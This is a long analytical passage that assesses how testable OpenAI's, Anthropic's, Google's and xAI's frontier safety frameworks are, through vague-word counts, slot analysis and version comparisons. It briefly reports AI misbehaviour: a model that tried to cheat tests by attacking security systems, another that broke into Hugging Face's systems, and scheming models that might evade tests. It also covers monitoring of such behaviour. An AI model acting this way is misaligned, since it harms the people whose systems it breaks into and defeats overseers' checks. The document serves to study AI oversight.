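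The same phrase becomes part of a commitment in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it "will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has such an argument, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". So both the trigger and the required action depend on vague words. Anthropic describes these commitments as "necessarily high-level and limited", and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply.

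A detector would treat all seven uses alike, although four are in recommendations, one is in the change log, and two are in the appendix. Of the two in the appendix, one states what Anthropic will require and the other describes competitors whose safety measures would trigger another promise.

The verdict "not a commitment" means only that there is no promise for the vague word to weaken. Some readers will think a vague promise would have been better.

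### Google's unnamed decision-makers

"Appropriate" can be harmless when the context identifies what it describes, as it did with the "appropriate" audio output in the Mercedes-Benz requirement. In Google's framework, a model past one of the misuse thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but neither the glossary nor the governance section identifies this body. The governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" without naming anyone who holds them.

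An outsider with Google's records could find out who approved a release. But Google could call any group that did so the appropriate one, so it is hard to see what the sentence rules out in practice, other than a release that nobody approved.

OpenAI and Anthropic both name their decision-makers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, and the board and trust must also approve it if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision. Naming these people and groups lets an outsider check whether the right ones made the judgment, although it doesn't clarify "sufficiently minimized" or "strong argument".

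### Counts for whole documents

The 18 findings come from selected passages, but a few expressions can also be counted throughout a framework. "Appropriate" appears 27 times in Google's framework, excluding two uses of "appropriateness". That is about three times per 1,000 words, with the word count estimated from the character count. "Sufficiently minimize" and "sufficiently minimized" together appear 21 times in OpenAI's framework, or about twice per 1,000 words.

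Both rates are high compared with software specifications. In the documents Femmer and colleagues studied, Smella found a total of only 1.0 open-ended terms per 1,000 words. The comparison is rough because those documents were mostly German and Smella's dictionary was made for a different purpose.

Of the 27 uses of "appropriate", six describe the unnamed governance bodies. Seven are in phrases such as "where appropriate" that make an action conditional or optional. For example, Google's section on risk management opens with "We conduct our risk management process as appropriate". The remaining 14 describe other things, such as security levels, safeguards and the authorities that Google might inform about a dangerous model.

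OpenAI's 21 uses are much more alike. By the author's reading, eight state the requirement to minimize risk, six describe how OpenAI assesses whether it has met that requirement, and the other seven mostly introduce examples. All 21 findings would be real instances of vagueness, but only eight (38%) would be in a sentence that states the commitment. One clear definition would fix all eight, so they are a single problem. A high count can come from many vague words or from one used consistently.

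### What OpenAI's criteria add to "sufficiently minimized"

When OpenAI introduced version 2 of its framework, it promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates its safeguards. The framework contains a good deal about safeguards, so we can check whether any of it amounts to a test.

For each release, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards that would address each one. For every safeguard, it identifies a way to measure how well the safeguard works and "an efficacy threshold". A measurement and a threshold together would make a test, but the framework doesn't include any of the thresholds or a rule for setting them.

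The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers what the model can do, the harms that could follow, how effective the safeguards are and the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't specify how the group should weigh these factors. The group can recommend deployment if it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize" the risk, but this test repeats the earlier phrase without clarifying it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

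The fourth consideration also means the standard can change. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the existing risk rises, and OpenAI's own release adds less to it. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in this situation if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition at least sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on how careful the competitor was.

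An appendix gives more detail about what would count as success. For misuse, OpenAI can establish that it has sufficiently minimized the risk by showing that "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm are "sufficiently addressed", which uses "sufficiently" again without defining it. OpenAI can address a vector with any of three claims: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The monitoring claim requires OpenAI to stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm" and "within an acceptable time frame". For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, one possible claim is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming.

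The appendix also lists ways to measure safeguards, such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, the share of harmful activity that monitors detect, and the resources hired attackers need to succeed. These are good candidates for a test because they have units, but OpenAI gives no passing value for any of them and describes the list as illustrative.

Still, the criteria give an outsider some things to check. With OpenAI's records, an outsider could check whether the group assessed the safeguards. Because the criteria refer to "all plausible known vectors", a critic could also object that OpenAI had overlooked a well-known method of attack. A single successful jailbreak might disprove the claim that users can't get dangerous help, if that claim is read literally. So an assessor could sometimes show that OpenAI had failed to minimize a risk sufficiently, though it would be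 much harder to show that it had succeeded.

OpenAI is more specific about security. The framework requires "appropriate security controls" for High models, and the appendix lists practices that include multi-factor authentication and 24-hour on-call staff for security incidents, both of which an auditor could check. Many of the other items are broad principles, and ailabwatch argues that it is impossible to judge the level of security from them.

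ailabwatch also objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right standard for *any* dangerous level of ability. OpenAI does use the same words for High and Critical models. The main difference is that a Critical model needs safeguards earlier. OpenAI presumably expects more of those safeguards too, but the phrase doesn't specify how much more.

OpenAI has published some of the missing numbers outside the framework. In August 2026 it described a system that monitors its models during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These limits are far more testable than "within an acceptable time frame", but they cover OpenAI's internal work and don't define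 an acceptable time for catching outside users who misuse a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, mentions that the company is working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, so more of these details may eventually become part of a formal policy.

### How OpenAI applied the phrase to Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its first Critical model, states that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of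 the tests, and Astra never did.

The share of jailbreak requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction. But OpenAI didn't publish a passing mark, so an outsider can't tell why blocking 91.5% of them was sufficient, or whether blocking 85% would have been too.

Whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough depends on what the refusals are for. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including programs that screen for misuse and tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. It also initially restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A refusal rate that would be inadequate alone may therefore be adequate when combined with these measures. An assessor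 would need a figure for the whole system, and a limit to compare it with, to check this.

Even with a passing mark, people could still question the tests. ailabwatch argues that testing a model's behaviour can't give strong evidence that it isn't scheming, because a scheming model might misbehave so rarely that it never does so during a test. Better wording in the framework wouldn't settle this dispute about the quality of the evidence.

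OpenAI may well have had internal efficacy thresholds for Astra's safeguards, since its process for selecting safeguards includes one for each. If so, someone with access to the thresholds could check whether the safeguards had met them. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the thresholds or to set them before it sees the results.

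## Untestable commitments that contain no vague word

OpenAI is free to set its efficacy thresholds after seeing the results. No word list could find this gap, because no word in the framework marks it. A different sort of program could catch some gaps of this kind fairly easily, but others need a reader who has the whole document in mind.

### Decisions left to the developer

In an appendix, OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation, since OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision "where necessary".

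Most word lists would flag nothing in the quoted words, and SREE would flag "all" for an unrelated reason. Yet this sentence affects every commitment OpenAI makes about risk. If OpenAI replaced "sufficiently minimized" with a numerical limit, it would still be unclear whether leadership could accept a residual risk above that limit, so the commitment might still be untestable.

Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer's duties include judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one.

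A program could search for verbs like "determine", "deem" and "approve" with the developer or its staff as the subject. Most matches would be harmless, because naming a decision-maker usually makes a commitment easier to check. A match is a problem when the framework sets no standard that the decision could fail to meet. An assessor could ask a language model whether any evidence would show the decision to be wrong under the framework, then read the framework to check the answer.

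### Standards that depend on competitors

All three developers tie some of their safeguards to what other companies do. As noted in the audit, OpenAI can relax its safeguards after a rival releases a model carelessly, if they stay "more protective" than the rival's. Google can treat its security as adequate if its measures "match or exceed" the protection given to other models of similar ability or risk.

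Google doesn't specify which other models count. Suppose three companies have similar models, and their security rates 8, 6 and 4 out of 10. The first company could drop to 4 if matching any one comparable model is enough, but only to 6 if it has to match all of them.

Anthropic's clause works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay its own development until it does. This can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. But because the condition covers *all* such competitors, one careless company is enough to switch the commitment off. (Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.)

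These clauses are unusually hard to test because other companies hold much of the evidence. An outsider with complete access to Google's records would still need a rival's records to compare the two companies' security.

Meta's 2025 framework used a related test: whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading, a model stops being unique as soon as another company releases one that can do the same thing, even though the world has become more dangerous. OpenAI credits Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for which risks to track, but it words the comparable criterion more carefully. A risk is "net new" if nobody could cause the harm using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, "without access to frontier AI", so rival models don't count towards the baseline.

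Smella's rule for comparatives would flag "more protective", though that rule was right only about half the time. It would miss "match or exceed", which contains no comparative adjective. A list of terms for other companies and their models, such as "competitor", "other developers" and "other models", would do much better. This is probably the easiest gap to search for, because the vocabulary is small.

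### Plans that don't exist yet

When one of Google's models reaches an "alert threshold", meaning that it may be nearing a critical capability level, Google will assess the risk. The assessment will inform "the formulation and application of a response plan". An outsider could check whether Google wrote a plan, but almost any plan would satisfy the commitment. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

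Google explains, reasonably, that it can't always anticipate what safeguards future models will need. But this means an outsider can't know in advance what the commitment requires.

A program could search for verbs like "develop", "define" and "specify" followed by nouns like "plan", "process" or "standard", and then check whether the promised document exists. This would work better for whole documents than for parts of them. A program could easily find Anthropic's roadmap, but would have difficulty determining whether a "standard" mentioned in one section is the same as the criteria in another.

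### "Eyes on everything"

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to "achieve an 'eyes on everything' state for our internal AI development". No company could literally do this, and an assessor couldn't measure it from the phrase alone. Anthropic explains in the next sentence that it will keep logs for "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models.

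The explanation is much more testable than the slogan. An outsider with Anthropic's records could pick an activity and check whether the company logged it. If the log were missing, though, Anthropic could reply that the activity wasn't critical. A program could flag any phrase in quotation marks that has no definition nearby. A better test would be for an assessor to delete the slogan and see whether the commitment still means anything, as it does here.

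A second problem is that the sentence may not be a commitment. It appears in a list that begins "We will", and a footnote describes the column as a summary of "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". One of those artifacts is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the policy's introduction describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Someone who has read the introduction may therefore read the sentence as a goal, even though the table presents it as a promise.

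The goals are still useful because Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and, for some, states how confident it is of success. For one goal about assessing its models' alignment, it had high confidence in most parts and moderate confidence in the parts that use interpretability (techniques for examining a model's internal workings). It published an update in October 2026. Few firmer promises in any framework come with this much information about whether the company expects to keep them.

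A detector that reads one sentence at a time can't detect when text on another page changes how binding that sentence is. One simple precaution is to search first for disclaimers such as "not hard commitments", "cannot commit" and "should not be construed", and have a person mark which passages each one covers. A language model given the whole document might be able to mark them, but someone would have to check its work.

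### Promises that the developer can change

OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and leadership makes the final decision, as it does for deployments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it could comply without giving advance notice.

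The power to amend matters in practice. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. OpenAI's planned rewrite also comes just as its models are approaching the thresholds, according to Axios.

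A program can easily find an amendment clause, but it need only flag it once per document, because the clause qualifies every commitment equally. It is more useful to save each version of the document and compare it with the next. An amendment clause doesn't make the current text untestable, because an outsider can still check whether the developer kept a promise while it was in force.

### Missing parts

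If a Google model shows enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might undermine human control, Google will carry out "periodic residual risk assessments". "Periodic" means recurring, so an assessment every ten years would qualify. Google doesn't give an interval in that passage or promise to publish the results. By contrast, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

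The missing level of assurance in OpenAI's sections on safeguards is also why ailabwatch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A word list can only flag words that are present, so detecting missing parts requires a list of the parts to expect. The formal logic behind ClarifySTL provided such a list for timing requirements. An assessor can use a looser list for safety commitments.

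### Slot analysis

In slot analysis, the assessor tries to fill eight slots for a single commitment with the developer's own words. The words can come from anywhere in the framework, including footnotes and appendices. If the framework has nothing for a slot, the assessor records the slot as empty and doesn't guess what the drafter meant.

The table applies this to two passages. The first is OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The second is Anthropic's promise to publish regular risk reports.

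| Slot | Question | OpenAI: halting development | Anthropic: risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | OpenAI, by implication | Anthropic |
| Trigger | When does the duty apply? | A model reaches Critical, in OpenAI's "holistic judgment" | Always |
| Action | What must they do? | Halt "further development", without saying of which models | Publish a report |
| Standard | How well must they do it? | A "Critical standard", not described | A list of required contents |
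| Deadline | By when? | No time for starting; ends once OpenAI specifies the safeguards | Every 3–6 months |
| Evidence | What could an outsider examine? | None required for a halt | The public report, with each redaction disclosed |
| Decider | Who judges whether they did it? | OpenAI's leadership; the board may reverse it | Anyone, for the date; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for adequacy |
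| Consequence | What follows a breach? | Unspecified "corrective action" for substantiated reports | The same, plus an outside review of procedure about once a year |

Anthropic's promise is partly testable. Anyone can check the dates and compare a report with the list of contents, but judging the quality of the analysis is much harder. Four or five slots in OpenAI's promise are empty or nearly empty, although it sounds far stricter and "halt" is a precise verb.

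The most important gap is that the halt clause referred to a standard nobody outside OpenAI could look up. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but version 2 was still in force when it classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI didn't break a commitment by failing to update the framework in time, because "we expect" isn't a promise.

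Whether a commitment can be tested usually depends on its trigger, action, standard, deadline and evidence slots. The consequence slot affects how much reason the developer has to comply, but an assessor can find out whether the developer broke the commitment even if that slot is empty. The decider slot matters most when the standard is weak.

Slot analysis is slower than a word search, and applying it to every sentence would produce many findings, because ordinary prose often leaves slots empty. It therefore makes sense to use it only on the most important commitments, such as those about deployment, security and halting development. Software can identify actors and actions from grammar fairly well, but finding the standard is harder, since it may be thirty pages away under another name. A language model could propose the contents of each slot with a quotation, which a person could check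 quickly, but nobody appears to have measured how accurately models do this on safety frameworks.

### Did OpenAI halt development of Astra?

The events of August 2026 show what the empty slots in the halt clause mean in practice. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the stricter security controls the company was introducing and reports that it was pausing activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Other work on the model continued. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical.

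(The two-week training pause was a separate measure. OpenAI describes it as a response to an incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

If the clause applied only once OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, OpenAI kept its promise, because by then it had specified the new controls. If the clause applied as soon as Astra had the relevant abilities, OpenAI continued some development when it should have stopped. Or a halt may have been due on August 7 and ended the same day, because the clause requires OpenAI only to have *specified* safeguards, and its announcement listed them.

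OpenAI's records could show what it specified and when, but not which reading is right. A word-list detector would not have flagged "halt further development".

Even careful readers can fill gaps in a commitment without noticing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its framework required. The halt clause is stricter in that it requires a halt rather than a slowdown, but weaker in that OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards before resuming, rather than have them in place. A separate clause requires safeguards during development, but its standard is "sufficiently minimize".

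### The affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

The published work closest to slot analysis is by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They studied the framework's "affordances", a term from psychology and design for what an object makes possible for a particular person. A speed bump, for example, pushes drivers to slow down, but they can ignore it in a way they can't ignore a locked gate.

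Their model sorts such effects by strength. An object can *demand* or *refuse* an action, and nobody can work around either effect. Its weaker effects are to *request*, *encourage* or *discourage* the action, or simply *allow* it. The researchers applied these labels to passages about OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They coded the rule against filibustering as refusing the advisory group any power to block leadership, and the board's power to reverse decisions as only requesting that the board intervene.

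They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI prioritized evaluations in only three of these categories and covered only some of the risks in each.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands none. They also find that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. They argue that the framework therefore doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation.

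The third finding is the best supported, because OpenAI's text explicitly lets leadership reject the group's recommendations or act without them. The other two have weaker support. The evidence for "encourages" is mainly that version 2 dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational role. Dropping a label seems closer to *allowing* deployment, and "allow" is the neutral term on the researchers' own scale. Their example, OpenAI's o1, came out before version 2.

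The claim that the framework demands nothing rests partly on the observation that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is also true of a contract or a statute. If a demand has to be impossible to work around, no document can make one, and that standard can't distinguish a strict policy from a loose one. A contract has force because a court can enforce it. The researchers' model can account for enforcement under "conditions", which include institutional legitimacy, but their coding tables label only the text. They acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation.

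The tables also leave out OpenAI's two strongest sentences, the promise not to deploy until risks are sufficiently minimized and the rule about halting development. Coding these would have been the hardest test of the conclusion. The paper reports no measure of agreement between coders, although much of its argument depends on the difference between "requests" and "demands". It also describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the board's safety committee, citing the announcement of the committee's formation, but Altman had left the committee in September 2024, a year before the paper appeared.

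Astra partly tests the conclusion. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, tightened its security and said the framework required stronger safeguards. So the framework seems to have influenced what the company did, although the Hugging Face incident would probably have led to some of the same changes. This doesn't refute Coggins and colleagues, because a company can follow a policy it is free to override, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

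Their main conclusion therefore holds in the limited sense that the text lets OpenAI's leadership go ahead unless the board reverses the decision. But a guarantee requires much more than testability. Anthropic's original promise to test its models every three months also guaranteed nothing, but outsiders could still learn that the company had missed the deadline by three days.

### Passing a word-list check without adding a test

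A drafter can reduce the number of findings from a word-list detector by deleting the words it flags. The three invented rewrites below do this to OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". None of them contains a word from the usual lists.

| Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|
| "until the associated risks are minimized" | Literally requires the lowest possible risk, but with no way to show that OpenAI has reached it |
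| "until the safeguards meet the deployment standard" | Moves the question to a standard that doesn't exist |
| "until OpenAI Leadership has approved the safeguards" | Easy to check, but no longer requires low risk |

The first rewrite sounds stricter than the original, but OpenAI would still have to decide when to stop reducing the risk. This is the judgment that "sufficiently" referred to, and readers would no longer have that word to alert them to it. The second rewrite has the same fault as the real "Critical standard". An assessor using slot analysis would find the standard slot empty in both rewrites.

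The third is a harder case because it really is testable. OpenAI's records would show whether leadership had approved the safeguards. But the commitment now requires only that approval, so OpenAI could keep it while releasing a very dangerous model. An assessor has to compare what the two versions require as well as how easily someone could check them.

Deleting the whole sentence would also reduce the number of findings, so a framework that omits a commitment can look better than one that states it vaguely, as with the banks whose privacy policies didn't mention data retention.

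An honest drafter could do any of this. If a program underlines "sufficiently" and offers no replacement, deleting the word is the quickest way to remove the underline. The risk would grow if outsiders ranked companies by their number of findings, because companies would then have a reason to lower the count itself.

Simple deletions would be less effective against language-model detectors, but a drafter could keep rewording a sentence until the model no longer flagged it. Someone could also game slot analysis by filling every slot with something trivial. For example, "By December 31, the Safety Advisory Group will hold a meeting about safeguards and publish the date" commits OpenAI to almost nothing, even though it names an actor, an action, a deadline and some evidence.

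An assessor who has both drafts can catch most of these tricks. For every finding that disappears, they should ask which slot the new wording fills and whether the developer must still do everything the earlier draft required.

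## Expert assessments and changes between framework versions

Developers have revised their frameworks often enough that we can compare pairs of real drafts. Experts have also rated the frameworks without using word lists. We can use the ratings and revisions together to test smell detection, by seeing whether the number of vague words goes up when a framework becomes harder to check.

### SaferAI's ratings

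The organisation SaferAI assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Four areas count equally towards the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

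Cohere had the lowest total, 8%, and Anthropic the highest, 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a developer would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

These totals don't measure vagueness, because a developer also loses marks for omitting a subject altogether. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for new kinds of risk, for instance. A few of the criteria are much closer to testability:

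| What the developer should provide | Result |
|---|---|
| A defined limit on acceptable risk | All below 25%; Meta highest, at 22% |
| A limit that combines likelihood and severity | None above 10% |
| Measurable capability thresholds | Eight of twelve at 10% or below |
| Measurable standards for deployment safeguards | None above 10% |

The researchers give "meaningful uplift" as an example of a vague standard for capability thresholds, which developers use without specifying how much help is meaningful. For safeguards, they looked for standards such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% and found none in any framework. OpenAI scored highest (75%) for describing what its deployment safeguards should achieve, but no more than 10% for measurable standards. This fits the audit's finding that OpenAI lists many things to measure but gives no passing values.

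The peer ceiling shows which faults a developer could fix by copying a rival. It is 75% for governance, so a company that refers to an unnamed "appropriate governance function" can find better examples in other frameworks. For risk analysis, it is 39%. xAI quantifies the harm from misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but no developer pairs the size of a harm with an acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for defining and measuring acceptable risk may not exist yet.

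### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on judgment. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the areas, and another made it for governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the group revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This should make the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how often independent assessors would have agreed. The researchers acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

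The study covers only the framework documents, not what companies do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a threshold whether or not it is sensible, so a developer could score well with a precise one that is far too high to prevent harm.

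SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but other ratings reverse that order. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also placed Google DeepMind higher. Those ratings take account of safety research and model cards, while SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, so the disagreement is mostly about what to rate. SaferAI's one-point gap also means little because individual scores move in steps of 10 to 25 points.

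Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 and Google's 20% is for version 3.0.

### xAI: "would" becomes "may"

xAI and Google both revised their frameworks while the SaferAI study was under way. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. Stelling and colleagues found that the draft used "would" for commitments and the final version used "may" throughout. In February xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and by August the wording was "we may notify". A commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards also disappeared. xAI lost marks on five criteria as a result. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found no published explanation of the changes from xAI.

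A word list works well for detecting a change from "would" to "may" between versions. Most lists of discretionary wording include "may" but not "would", so the number of findings rises as the commitments get weaker.

The change didn't affect every sentence, because parts of the draft were already optional. The February draft (xAI, 2025) outlines thresholds and procedures "that could be used" to manage risk, and the August version (xAI, 2025) outlines ones that the company "may utilize". QuARS lists both "could" and "may" as weak words, so its count would stay the same, which is correct because neither wording commits xAI to anything.

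### Google: the missing "2x"

Google has a capability threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, seven months later, Google shortened the second part to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

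A word list would flag "substantially" once in each version, but an assessor would find version 3.0 much harder to apply. With version 2.0, they could estimate the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024, double it, and compare the result with the current rate. Version 2.0 gave doubling only as an example ("e.g."), so people could still have argued about whether a 1.8-fold increase qualified, but hardly about whether a tripling did. With version 3.0, the assessor has to choose both the size of the increase and the period to compare with. If the rate of progress had already doubled by 2025, a comparison with 2025 would not show that acceleration.

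Google also dropped "can" from the threshold. Read literally, version 3.0 no longer covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research but that nobody has used for this. NASA's ARM tool counts "can" as a sign of optional wording, so it would report one fewer finding in version 3.0, the weaker version. Zhu points out that Google's announcement described the new definitions as "sharpened".

Version 2.0 also named three councils with a role in oversight, and Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 replaced them with "appropriate governance function". A word-list detector would rate the deployment rule no vaguer than before, because the rule already contained the word "appropriate" in version 2.0. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes that version as requiring approval by "the appropriate corporate governance body". The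 councils were named on another page, and Google removed their names but kept the vague phrase.

The same rule became harder to check, but it also became stricter in one respect because it covered more cases. It applied to "general availability" releases in version 2.0 and to external deployments in general in version 3.0.

Two other changes concern what happens after release. Google had promised that its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable, "will be updated" through testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary", wording that a word list would catch. Google also replaced a list of four sources of evidence, including incidents of misuse and continued testing, with the general phrase "post-market monitoring", which contains no suspect word.

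### What version 3.1 restored

Google restored very little of the lost precision in version 3.1, published in April 2026. Google still defines the threshold by "historical rates", without the "2x" or the 2020–2024 baseline, and the new governance section doesn't name the councils. Google removed "if deemed necessary" from the sentence about safety cases but kept "may". The new version also mentions information about incidents, which partly restores one of the four sources of evidence. Google also changed its promise that the framework would be "updated at least once a year" to a promise that it would be "reviewed" that often, which doesn't require any changes to the framework.

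Version 3.1 is still stricter than 3.0 in important ways. It adds the lower, "tracked" capability levels and recommends stronger security, with examples such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Zhu counts ten strengthened commitments, six weakened ones and eleven new ones. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI also considers the new version a "meaningful improvement", but calls one of the new thresholds "notably vague" and the governance section "thin".

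Ranking the two versions by total vague-word findings would probably put version 3.1 below version 3.0, even though experts prefer 3.1. By the author's count, "significant" appears twice in version 3.0 and 19 times in version 3.1, mostly because the new levels are for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. "Appropriate" went from 25 uses to 27, although the document also grew from 16 pages to 20.

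The extra findings are valid, and the GovAI reviewer also objects that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. But most of the extra findings come from one undefined word, and the lower levels it makes vague did not exist in version 3.0. Adding a vague commitment raises the count even if the developer had previously promised nothing on the subject.

### Anthropic's repairs

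Developers sometimes find faults in their own wording. The three-day delay in testing that Anthropic admitted in October 2024 was one of four shortfalls in Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy. There were three others:

- It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and taking the best.
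- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer" in the policy, a safety margin for growth in its models.

The delay and the replaced tests both involved ambiguous wording that a search for listed vague words would probably miss. For example, a three-month interval could end when the next round of testing starts or when it finishes, and this ambiguity doesn't depend on a word like "appropriate". When Anthropic clarified the wording, it also lengthened the interval, which made the commitment less demanding.

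A number, such as the one in the 6x buffer, makes a commitment testable only if someone can measure what it refers to. Anthropic explained that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about such a margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it updated the policy to acknowledge this.

Anthropic's threshold about two years of AI progress in one year had a ratio, a baseline and no word that a vagueness list would flag, but it could refer either to the abilities of AI systems or to researchers' productivity. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity, but a shortage of computing power meant that AI systems improved only 1.3 times as fast. The model would cross the threshold on the productivity reading and fall well short on the other. Anthropic fixed the wording in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect.

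Anthropic wrote that neither this clarification nor the one about its freedom to pause significantly changed the policy's substance, and it mentioned smaller edits elsewhere. Zhu compared both versions in full and found 61 commitments, of which 56 were unchanged, four weaker and one new. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every change marked, so a careful reader could have found all five changes. The company's written summaries didn't fully identify two of them, including a change to which internal models a risk report must cover.

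### Revisions across the industry

Zhu's study covers twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of 306 changes that altered what an existing commitment required, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. If all of these are counted as improvements, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48%.

Readers can't rely on a developer's own summary to find weakened commitments. Developers published summaries of eight of the revisions, and these did not clearly identify 64% of the changes. For about half of the changes in that 64%, the summary at least mentioned the right group of commitments. The summaries did not clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

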